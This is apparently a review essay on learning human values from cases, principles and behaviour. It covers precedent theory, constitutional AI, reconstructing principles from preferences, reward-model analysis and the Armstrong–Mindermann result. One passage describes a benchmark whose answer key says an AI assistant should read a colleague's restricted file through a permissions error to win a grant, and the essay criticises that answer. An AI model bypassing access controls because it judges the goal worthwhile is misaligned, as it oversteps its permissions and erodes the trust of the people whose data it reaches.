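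In case 3, both choices are consistent with the earlier decisions. If you take the neighbour because of the injury, you rank injury above reliance and the dying father together, and no earlier case conflicts with that. If you drive the friend because she relies on you and her father is dying, you rank those two factors together above injury, which is also allowed because case 2 ranked injury only above reliance by itself. But you can't drive the friend and give her reliance on you as the whole reason.

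Suppose a person decides case 3 in the friend's favour and cites both factors. The learner must then treat identical cases the same way. If the person had cited only the dying father, the decision would also cover a friend who could easily take a taxi. A cautious variant, the result model, always counts every factor on the winning side as part of the reason (*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers*, 2022), so each decision settles fewer new cases.

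A weakness of the theory is that it ranks sets of factors without weighting them, so any extra factor on the losing side, however slight, can reopen a settled question. If case 3 recurs and you are also tired, the question is open again, because injury and tiredness together have never lost to reliance and a dying father. This is so even though tiredness is a trivial consideration that lost to reliance alone in case 1.

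A simplicity prior has the opposite fault. The learner rightly leaves out an exception for tiredness, because it would correct no misfits. But the learner also has no verdicts about dying fathers, so it would apply "injury beats reliance" to case 3 without flagging that nobody had considered such a case. A learner could combine both methods by using the priorities to identify open cases, having a person decide the ones with high stakes, and using the simplicity prior to settle the rest.

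Human verdicts also contradict one another, as the kidney studies found, but the original theory assumes a consistent set of cases. Canavotto examines a version, suggested by Horty, in which a decision may not add new inconsistency to the existing cases. Canavotto proves that this version always permits at least one decision and never imposes contradictory duties. Checking a decision is also feasible. With 20 factors on each side, there are about a trillion pairs of opposing reasons, but Canavotto's shortcut needs at most 1,500 comparisons for 1,000 past cases split evenly between the sides. But the method ignores how many people support each ranking. If 99 people rank injury above reliance and one person does the reverse, a later decision may follow either ranking, whereas a two-part code would treat the lone verdict as a probable error.

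Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit have proposed building machine ethics on this theory. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), a report on a research seminar, summarizes the proposal, which is to build up a body of norms piecemeal from many people's decisions about particular circumstances. One possible application is a robot childminder, which parents could correct one incident at a time without first writing a complete code of conduct.

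### Written principles for language models

Developers can guide language models in plain words, so they can choose how general to make the guidance. An early test was *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), by Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They trained chatbots on feedback from an AI that judged answers by written principles, and compared long lists of principles with a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalized well from the single principle and expressed no interest in goals such as power, but more detailed lists gave finer control over specific kinds of harm. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable. It still illustrates conditional description length, because five words are enough only for a model that already knows a great deal about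 people.

Developers' published documents now combine general guidance with a few fixed rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. One reason it gives for favouring judgement is that narrow rules may generalize badly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the user, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. This is a worry about simplicity, since the model would adopt a short explanation of its training that nobody intended. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly separates rules that users and developers can't override from defaults that they can.

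Such documents usually come from the developer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) presents Grounded Constitutional AI, a way of deriving one from what many people say. Half of the principles come from the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and half from what people said in a survey about how AI should behave. A language model rewrites each statement as a general principle, and a program groups similar ones. The language model then summarises each group, and a scoring step selects the best.

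Bell and colleagues compared the resulting ten-principle constitution with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles from people's choices without their reasons. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 10 preferred the other. On moral grounding, 43 rated the new one higher and 2 rated it lower. On coherence, 25 rated it higher and 9 lower, and most of the rest rated the two equally. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the two sets scored about the same on most measures, and the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI did better on fairness. People seem to have valued the coverage of the whole list more than the wording of individual principles.

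They also trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers classified the answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of those from the model with the new constitution and 37 per cent of those from the other. The two models scored almost the same on a general knowledge test, at 62.4 and 62.1 per cent. Because the new method added both written reasons and survey answers, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

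### Guidance from cases

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher, argues that judges have long faced the same choice between rules and examples. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), he compares constitutions for AI to Ronald Dworkin's view that judges interpret the law in light of principles. He compares guidance from cases to Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy. Judges use both rules and examples, starting with statutes and then using precedents to work out what the statutes mean in practice. When the precedents support several rules, judges turn to considerations such as justice and policy. General principles could guide a value learner in the same way when earlier decisions leave a case open, as in the third airport case.

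*Case Repositories* (2023), by Feng and colleagues, is one of the proposals Caputo cites and describes how to assemble a collection of cases for this purpose. Researchers gather questions that people might ask an AI in some field, and ask experts which features of a case matter. A language model then writes variations, and members of the public judge and improve them. The judged cases can serve as precedents for a model. The variations are useful because they can test one feature at a time, whereas cases from ordinary use may never separate, say, a user's age from the seriousness of the request.

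A verdict without a reason can mislead a learner, even when the verdict is correct. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase in English, and a longer one asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. An annotator preferred the longer answer. A model might infer that people like detail, but the annotator's stated reason was that the shorter answer sounded dismissive. In Horty's theory, these two explanations would produce different priorities, which would have different consequences for the next case.

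*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes GRACE, an architecture that includes reasons in the feedback. It separates an AI agent into three parts. A moral module uses explicit logic to work out which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module chooses the most effective action within those limits, and a guard blocks any action outside them. A moral advisor (a person or a committee) corrects single cases by naming the wrong action, the type of action that was expected, and the reason. For instance, the advisor might tell a therapy chatbot that because the patient had hinted at self-harm, it should have assessed the risk instead of changing the subject. The system adds that reason to its theory, where people can inspect and dispute it.

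Jahn and colleagues argue that fixed rules can't cover the variety of situations in therapy, and that it is hard to tell why a model trained only on examples acted as it did. Their architecture addresses both problems in principle. So far they offer the therapy example as an illustration and mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models. It is not yet clear whether corrections from many advisors would form a coherent theory, or whether the system would reliably recognise the relevant features in a real conversation.

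### When to think past the rule

Another version of the middle view treats simple rules as shortcuts. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from contractualism, the view that what we should do depends on what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working that out takes a lot of time and effort, so an AI should usually follow rules that approximate such agreements, and think further when a case is unusual and the stakes are high. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m., but if every neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party, enforcing the ban helps nobody. The agreement that justifies the rule also explains the exception, so the learner doesn't have to store the exception separately.

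One way to formalize this is to choose the method of deciding, m, that maximises

E[ ∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from it compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method, including the cost of storing a complicated rule. Suppose a rule gives each of two people a gain of 2 and costs 0.1, so it scores 3.9. If simulating a negotiation would give each person a gain of 3 at a cost of 3, it scores 6 and the AI should simulate. If it would raise their gains only to 2.2 at the same cost, it scores about 1.8 and the AI should follow the rule.

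Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 stories about AI agents that could break a rule. In the 120 easy stories, breaking the rule brought a small benefit to one party, and in the 120 hard ones everybody stood to gain a lot at little cost to the person whom the rule protected. In one hard story, an AI assistant can win a $1 million grant for a research group by reading a colleague's restricted file through a permissions error while the colleague is unreachable. The researchers gave four models each of four prompts:

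- The minimal prompt asked only for a yes-or-no answer.
- The rule-based prompt told the model to find the obvious rules and apply them.
- The bargaining prompt told it to simulate a negotiation among everyone affected.
- The mixed prompt told it to choose between rules and bargaining according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

All the prompts led to nearly perfect scores on the easy stories. On the hard ones, rule-based prompting used few tokens (the units of text a model produces) but was often wrong, while bargaining was almost always right and used the most tokens. The mixed prompt fell between them and helped most with the smallest model, o4-mini.

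These results are good evidence that a prompt can make a model spend more effort on harder cases, but weak evidence that the extra effort leads to better moral judgements. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard, and the bargaining prompt told the models to look for it. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard story and obey it in every easy one, so a single exception, "unless everyone gains a lot and the harm is minor", would get all 240 right. Many people would also reject the official answer about the restricted file, because an AI that bypasses access controls whenever it expects its colleagues to agree would be hard to trust.

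### Exceptions, cases and vocabulary

Critics of the middle view worry that each exception may have exceptions of its own, until the principle is useless. A learner can test for this by tracking how many exceptions its hypothesis needs as it learns more verdicts. If the number of exceptions rises as fast as the number of verdicts, the principle isn't compressing anything, but if it levels off, the principle is still useful. As another defence, Väyrynen suggests looking for an explanation that covers both the principle and its exceptions. Perhaps inequality is bad when it is unfair or fails to benefit everyone. Then it isn't bad when those with less chose to have less, or when it leaves everyone better off. An explanation like this can replace a whole list of exceptions, but it may also be wrong in cases nobody has examined.

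The choice of cases matters at least as much as the choice of principles, and the data Bell and colleagues used show how much a source can leave out. They searched for words related to safety and fairness in annotators' reasons for preferring one chatbot answer, and in people's direct statements about which principles AI should follow. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5 per cent of the reasons and 10.7 per cent of the direct statements, and words related to fairness in 0.7 and 11.5 per cent. People seldom mention a danger while comparing two harmless answers, so a learner that took its principles only from everyday comparisons would conclude that safety hardly matters. Bell and colleagues therefore describe their constitutions as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

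Order matters too when earlier decisions bind later ones. If one community decides the third airport case for the friend and another decides it for the neighbour, two learners that had agreed on everything will diverge from then on, even though both followed the rules of precedent. Courts have appeals and can overrule old decisions, and a value learner would need some equivalent.

The hardest objection is that Horty's theory works out how factors rank, but someone has to supply the factors and state which side each one favours. Humour can count for or against a remark, so it would have to enter as at least two factors. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a richer version in which intermediate factors lie between the basic facts and the main issues. A threat with a gun and a threat of blackmail could both support the factor "duress", so that a decision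 about one would guide decisions about the other. Intermediate factors let each decision guide more cases, but they also give whoever chooses them more influence over the results.

Language models reduce this problem because they can identify features that nobody listed and describe them in ordinary words. An advisor could tell such a model that a joke was cruel because the listener had just lost her job, even if nobody had listed "recently lost a job" as a factor. The model still has to infer whether the reason was the lost job, recent bad news in general, or the presence of her former colleagues. Each reason would lead to a different rule, and a single correction fits all of them.

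## What the data show about how far human values compress

If a few principles cover most cases, a short list of them should reproduce most of people's verdicts. Researchers have tested this mainly on choices between chatbot answers, because large collections of such choices exist. In making these choices, people judge tone, detail and accuracy more often than morality, so the results are only indirect evidence about moral values.

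The accuracy of a compressed model means little unless we also know how accurate an uncompressed model is and how often people agree with one another. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B. A rule that gives everyone the same verdict can match at most 70 per cent of their choices, however long the rule is. In the two-part code, even a perfect model of the group's preferences would save only 0.12 bits per choice on such pairs.

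### From choices to a list of principles

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Bell and colleagues used as their point of comparison, treats the problem explicitly as compression. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Their method has five steps:

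1. A language model sees one pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and records which answer the principle favours or that it doesn't apply.
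5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

A language model then judges pairs with the list in its prompt. The method works well when a short list produced the choices. In one test, three arbitrary rules (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice-cream over raspberry) generated 30 choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 87 per cent of them with the list it had worked out, and 38 per cent without it. Skipping the last two steps and picking principles at random lowered the score to 52 per cent.

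Human choices were harder to reproduce. The AlpacaEval dataset has 648 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. Findeis and colleagues used 65 pairs to produce five principles and another 65 to test them. With the principles, GPT-4o matched the majority's choice 68.5 per cent of the time. A small reward model tuned on the same training pairs matched it 69.2 per cent of the time. Dubois and colleagues (2023), who collected the human judgements for *AlpacaFarm*, reported that a single annotator agreed with the majority of the others about 66 per cent of the time. So GPT-4o with five principles predicted the majority about as well as one more person would.

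The principles account for little of this result, because GPT-4o had already learned what people tend to like and matched 72.6 per cent of the choices without a list. To test how much information a list could carry, the researchers reversed every choice, so that the list had to counteract what the model had learned. GPT-4o alone then matched about 27 per cent of the choices. A new list raised this to 66 per cent, but the single instruction "pick the answer you would normally reject" would have raised it to about 73 per cent if GPT-4o had followed it perfectly.

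The two-part code leads to a similar conclusion. At 68.5 per cent accuracy, recording a choice takes about 0.90 bits instead of 1. Five principles of ten words each, at a modest five bits per word, take 250 bits, so they would start to save space only after about 2,500 choices. The 65 training choices take only 65 bits to write out in full. Although such a list doesn't compress these choices, it is worth having because people can read and correct it.

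The list may also compress something other than values. In a separate search for biases, Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favouring the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 per cent of choices in Chatbot Arena, another large dataset, and 58 per cent in PRISM. Probably nobody holds that principle. The researchers stress that a principle can fit the choices without being the reason for them, and that very different lists can fit equally well.

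A successor, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), replaces the first step, in which a language model has to guess at explanations, with sparse autoencoders. These networks break a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. The paper identifies a small number of readable features across seven datasets. It also separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. The distinction matters because a short list can omit a value that the pairs never test, such as safety in everyday comparisons, without losing accuracy.

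### What the reader of the list contributes

A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters. They produced lists of 30 principles with six language models on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, then applied each list in several ways. They also tried a refined method, which discards weak principles early and rewrites middling ones after showing the model cases where they succeed and fail. The average results on new choices were:

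| How the list is applied | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole list and judges | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Each principle votes and the majority wins | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree trained on the votes | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Although they used the same list of original principles, the language model judge and the majority vote picked the same answer only 73 per cent of the time. Each choice was between two answers, so in the other 27 per cent of cases one method was right and the other wrong.

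Language models differ even in how they apply a single principle. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72 per cent of the time for the original principles and 73 per cent for the refined ones. One model that repeated the task matched its own earlier judgements about 81 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore random, but a good part of it comes from how they interpret the words.

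The list is therefore only part of the description of people's preferences, and the rest depends on how the person or model applying it interprets it. Thirty principles interpreted by GPT-4o are a different hypothesis from the same thirty interpreted by DeepSeek, and both hypotheses are longer than the list itself. This matters especially for the middle view, because a hedged principle requires even more interpretation.

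The refined principles closely resemble the ones that defenders of the middle view have in mind. One, for example, favours concrete details about features unless the user has asked for brevity. Adding exceptions like this raised the agreement between the judge and the majority vote to 78 per cent. It also raised the accuracy of the majority vote by about 4 points, but the judge's accuracy by only 1 point, which suggests that the judge was mostly applying these exceptions already.

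Some of the original lists also overfitted badly. In the list that DeepSeek produced for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about 2 of the 520 training pairs and got them right. The median principle applied to none of the new pairs. Such principles resemble the clauses that philosophers write to fit a single trolley case. Lists with similar accuracy also differed in content. On PRISM, one model's list scored 65.7 per cent and was largely about understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while another's scored 66.0 per cent and favoured inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow.

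Clifford and colleagues also show that a rule's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. "Go with the majority" is a short instruction in English, but they prove that a decision tree needs at least 16,384 endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles, whereas a strict ranking of the same principles needs only 59. A learner that measures simplicity by tree size will therefore tend to find rankings like those in Horty's theory of precedent, even if people weigh many small considerations together. In these data, majority voting did slightly better than ranking, though the difference is within the margin of error.

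### A few directions in a reward model

Another way to compress preferences is to look for a few important directions inside a reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a list of a few thousand numbers, called an embedding, and scores the answer with a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights define a direction, and answers further along it score higher.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 550,000 pairs of answers and subtracted the embedding of each rejected answer from that of the preferred one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. For a reward model built on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 such directions, the first one alone scored 73.5 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 73.3 per cent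 for a direction trained in the usual way.

They then combined the first 100 directions, weighting them for each type of task or preference. They set the weights using 15 examples for each part of RewardBench and 5 for each part of RPR, a test of more specific preferences such as humour and scientific rigour. As a check, they did the same with 100 random directions, drawn in two different ways.

| Directions used | Gemma-2B, RewardBench | Gemma-2B, RPR | Llama3-8B, RewardBench | Llama3-8B, RPR |
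|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained direction | 73.3% | 71.4% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions | 78.6–78.7% | 77.1–84.8% | 85.7–86.8% | 82.3–87.5% |
| First 100 principal components | 81.4% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 93.1% |

Using more than 100 components brought little further improvement, but that number depends on the embeddings and tests at least as much as on people, so it doesn't establish that human preferences have about 100 dimensions. With the smaller model, random directions produced about two-thirds of the improvement on RewardBench, so much of the benefit there came from having many directions to reweight. The principal components did better than random ones, so they do contain some information about preferences.

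Other researchers have looked for the dimensions along which individuals differ. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, model each person's reward as a mixture of a few reward functions that everyone shares, so that a new user needs only a few mixing weights. They reported an accuracy of 71.0 per cent on PRISM, compared with 62.5 per cent for one reward model for everybody. (Some related methods, such as *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), assume a shared structure of this kind from the start, so their use of few dimensions is no evidence that people's preferences have few.)

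The figure for LoRe turned out to be unreliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released code formatted preferred answers as ordinary text but rejected ones as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. Bose and colleagues indicated in correspondence that this fault had affected their published results. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected it, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the reward model they had started from. Before the correction, all the supposedly different dimensions had collapsed into one that detected the formatting, a very short rule that predicted the data almost perfectly but had nothing to do with what anyone preferred.

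Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a shared direction and a personal part. In one test, the shared direction alone predicted 63.3 per cent of choices on PRISM and 70.5 per cent on Community Alignment, a newer dataset. The original reward model scored 59.0 and 63.6 per cent. On Community Alignment, removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the typical user had supplied 225 comparisons. For users the model had never seen, personal weights learned from five comparisons were about 1 percentage point less accurate than the shared direction.

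This could mean that the method can't detect personal differences, so the researchers tested it on 60 invented users with conflicting tastes. A single shared direction predicted 52 per cent of their choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91 per cent. The method also found opposing preferences that the researchers had planted in PRISM's embeddings. It would probably have detected strong differences of this kind in the real data, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that the embeddings don't represent. About a third of real choices remained unexplained. An unknown share of that is noise, because PRISM's raters are inconsistent.

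As the elephant example showed, a single direction need not have a short description. Eldagla and colleagues' shared direction consists of 4,096 weights, which take about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. It is also hard to put into words. The researchers compared it with directions for concepts such as confidence and fluency, which they obtained from contrasting texts written by a language model. But the meaning of a word again depended on which model interpreted it. When a second language model wrote the texts from the same instructions, the new direction for "repetition" was about 104 degrees from the first.

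### Four components of a tuned model

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) examined what training changes in a small language model by comparing Llama-3.2-1B with a version tuned to follow instructions. Using 80 pairs of answers that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, Chaudhury copied the internal activity of one layer at a time from the tuned model into the original. He then measured how much more probable the preferred answer became relative to the rejected one. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. In one of these, copying only the four largest components of the activity had about the same effect as copying the whole layer (161.6 compared with 160.3).

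Chaudhury writes that the four components account for about 15 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity, which would make the result surprising. But his table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. If that is the share of variation the components capture, he copied almost all of the activity, so it is not surprising that the effect survived.

Even on the more favourable reading, the four components aren't a description of human values, because the tuned model used all its earlier layers to compute how strongly each should be present. The experiment also covers only one small model and 80 pairs, and tuning a model to follow instructions changes much besides its values.

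### Finding what a simple model misses

We can't tell from these accuracy figures whether a simple model's remaining errors are noise or structure it has missed. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) suggest a way to find out when there is a lot of data. They used part of the Moral Machine dataset, which contains about 40 million decisions by members of the public about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

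They started with a simple choice model, in which each character has a value and people tend to save the group with the higher total. They also trained a neural network on the same decisions. Nobody can read principles from the network, but with enough data, its predictions are closer to the true probability of each choice than the share of people who made that choice in the data. Suppose 62 of the 100 people who saw a dilemma spared the pedestrians, while the simple model predicted 55. That gap could easily be chance. If the network, trained on millions of similar dilemmas, also predicts 62, the simple model has probably missed something. If the network predicts 56, there is little left to explain.

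The researchers looked for the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, added a principle that would explain the difference, and repeated the process. Adding principles about how the groups differed, for example in age or sex, improved the simple model. The researchers also found, and confirmed in separate experiments, that people treated criminals as less than fully human, blamed children less than adults for crossing illegally, and assigned responsibility asymmetrically.

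A learner following the middle view would proceed this way. It could stop adding exceptions when a flexible model trained on the same data predicts no better than it does, a rule that doesn't depend on the strength of its prior. But the Moral Machine generated its dilemmas from a short list of characters and circumstances, so we can't tell from its data how many exceptions ordinary life would require.

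### Similarity judgements as a vocabulary

The number of exceptions a learner needs also depends on which cases it treats as alike. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this by giving learners a fixed table of the similarities between 50 actions. On each of up to 1,000 turns, a learner saw ten of the actions, chose one and received a reward based on how people had rated it.

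Part of their theory fits in one line. Suppose a learner knows the ratings y₁ and y₂ of two actions and must predict the rating of a third. If the new action is equally similar to both, the prediction is

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (σ² + d)

where c is the similarity between the new action and each old one, d is the similarity between the two old ones, and σ² is the variance, set to 1 here. Say that both old actions are kinds of theft rated −2, and that a person would put both similarities at 0.6. The prediction is then −1.5. A learner that puts c at 0.2 instead predicts −0.5 and treats a serious wrong as a minor one. A learner that makes an equally large mistake about d predicts −2, which is only half as far off. It therefore matters most that the learner relates new cases to familiar ones as people do.

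The experiments supported this. Wynn and colleagues first simulated the ratings and gave the learner a similarity table built from them, then corrupted more and more of the table. This setup favoured the learner, because the intact table already contained the answers. A more realistic test used people's ratings of the actions on ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness, and similarity tables from various language models. The closer a model's similarity judgements were to people's, the better the learner did on new actions and the fewer harmful actions it took while learning.

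The result supports measuring simplicity in terms of human concepts, although Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient. Two people can agree completely about which actions are similar and still disagree about which are wrong.

### How people learn rules from a few examples

People can learn a moral rule from far less data than any of these systems used. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) taught adults new rules by showing them examples of violations. After a single example of someone deliberately causing an outcome, participants inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it.

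They explain this kind of learning with the size principle, which comes from research on how children learn words. If a teacher picks examples at random from everything a rule forbids, then

P(n examples | rule) = (1 / number of things the rule forbids)ⁿ

Suppose a narrow rule forbids 10 kinds of act, and a broad rule forbids those 10 plus 20 ways of allowing the same outcome. Each example that fits both rules favours the narrow one by 3 to 1, or about 1.6 bits. If the narrow rule needs an extra 5-bit clause, four such examples are enough to justify it.

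In the earlier calculations with promises, the cases arrived regardless of the rule, so two rules that gave the same verdicts fitted equally well and the learner chose the shorter one. But when a teacher chooses the examples, what the teacher leaves out is also evidence, and a learner that ignores this will tend to adopt rules that are too broad. The size principle can also mislead the learner if the examples come from someone who hadn't thought of the other cases.

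In this illustration, one example gives odds of only 3 to 1, so participants who drew a firm conclusion from a single example probably already expected rules to be about what people do. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules*, found that this expectation can be learned. After learning three rules that forbade allowing an outcome, participants were more likely to read a new rule the same way. A value learner could similarly use the rules it has already learned to estimate which kinds of exception are common, and assign those exceptions shorter descriptions.

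## Why simplicity cannot tell values from mistakes

A teacher who gives examples of a rule wants people to work it out, but most behaviour isn't meant to teach anything. A woman who says she wants to quit smoking but keeps smoking may like it and talk of quitting only because people expect it. She may really want to quit but have a weak will. Or she may have no goal in the matter and just follow habits, including the habit of saying she wants to quit. All three explanations fit everything she says and does, but what would help her depends on which is true.

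Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't distinguish a person's values from their mistakes. They argue that adding a simplicity prior doesn't solve the problem.

### Planners and rewards

They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is the map from her reward function to her behaviour, and it includes all her skill, false beliefs and biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if

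p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows the human policy π completely, which is more than any real learner could know. Further observation can't help it choose between the compatible pairs of planner and reward, because they all predict the same behavior in every situation.

Any reward function R is compatible with any policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The same policy is therefore compatible with a reward function under which smoking is wonderful and with one under which it is terrible.

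The cost of this ignorance can be large. The regret of a course of action is how much less reward it brings than the best one would have. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that whatever the learner does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π′, R) ≥ ½ × (largest regret of any policy under any reward)

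Here π′ is the learner's own policy. The proof compares a reward function R with its negative. The learner's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the difference between the highest and lowest total reward possible under R, so at least one regret is half that difference or more. For example, a machine has to decide whether to hand the smoker a cigarette, and smoking is worth either 1 or −1 to her, with the opposite value for not smoking. Either choice risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and the machine cannot guarantee less.

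### Three degenerate pairs

This resembles the "no free lunch" theorems, whose limits a learner can usually overcome by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann show why that may not work here by constructing three compatible pairs that are simple but useless.

| Planner | Reward | Account of the smoker | What maximising the reward would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | She wants nothing | Any outcome is as good as any other |
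| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does | Let her do what she would have done anyway |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything except what she does | Get her to act differently |

In a short talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which makes the second account less strange than it looks.

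Each of these pairs is at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. Write K for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. The argument has three steps:

1. Every compatible pair yields the policy, because a program only has to apply p to R. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a few bits.
2. Each degenerate pair is the policy with a short wrapper around it, such as "ignore the reward and follow π". The greedy planner is a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one.
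3. So for every compatible pair (p, R), including the shortest, K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is the length of these short additions.

A similar argument covers the worst mistake a learner could make, getting her values exactly backwards. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the pair (−p, −R) fits her behaviour as well as (p, R) does. The two pairs differ by two minus signs. Engineers speak both of maximising rewards and of minimising costs, and which pair is shorter may depend only on which of these the language has a shorter word for.

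### What is proved and what is conjectured

The three-step argument assumes a "reasonable" language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one in which these conversions add at most a small number of bits, c. This rules out a language invented so that the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long. The assumption is easy to accept because the conversions take only a line or two in ordinary programming languages.

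A bigger gap in the argument is that the degenerate pair can be within c bits of the shortest pair without being the shortest. If the true pair were the shortest way to produce her behaviour and the wrapper took 30 bits, a simplicity prior would favour the true pair over the degenerate one by about a billion to one. The same construction is possible in physics, where "an empty universe, plus a law that lists everything that happens" fits all the evidence. If the real laws are the shortest way to generate the list, a simplicity prior still favours them, because the wrapper only makes the description longer.

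So the case against simplicity also depends on the true pair being well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and give three reasons.

The first is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about bias. It determines how far each of her actions falls short of the best one in every situation. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to account for such details. In the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is either zero everywhere or the same at every step.

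The second reason is that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias. In one study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Choosing one sensible pair therefore means adding facts about who is judging, which the policy doesn't contain. The third reason is that philosophers and economists have spent a very long time looking for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

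The first reason is weaker than it seems, because information that follows from a short program adds no complexity. If the shortest program for her behaviour already applies her real planner to her real reward, the facts about her biases add no complexity either. The second reason is stronger, because it concerns information that her behaviour doesn't contain. It also suggests that there may be no single true pair. The shortest program for her behaviour would probably have many parts, including cravings, habits, plans and concern for her children, and nothing in it would label the craving for nicotine as a value or as a fault in carrying out her values. The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproved. Even if it is false, a learner would still need a reason to treat the shortest split as the right one.

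Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the complexity of the reward favours the zero reward, and limiting only that of the planner favours the greedy one. Even if the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, a learner could use one of these degenerate pairs in some situations and the other in the rest.

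### Fixing the planner

A simplicity prior becomes useful again once someone specifies the planner. Suppose the smoker lights up on 95 per cent of the occasions when she could, and that she chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Her reward for smoking must then exceed her reward for not smoking by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If a craving adds 4 to the pull of smoking without being part of what she values, the same 95 per cent implies a difference of about −1.1. She would then rather not smoke, and without the craving she would smoke only about a quarter of the time.

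With either planner fixed, the data determine the gap. If the learner also has to choose the planner, adding a craving makes the explanation longer without improving its fit to the data. If the craving takes 20 bits to describe, the prior favours the view that she simply likes smoking by about a million to one, and seeing her smoke more cigarettes does not change those odds.

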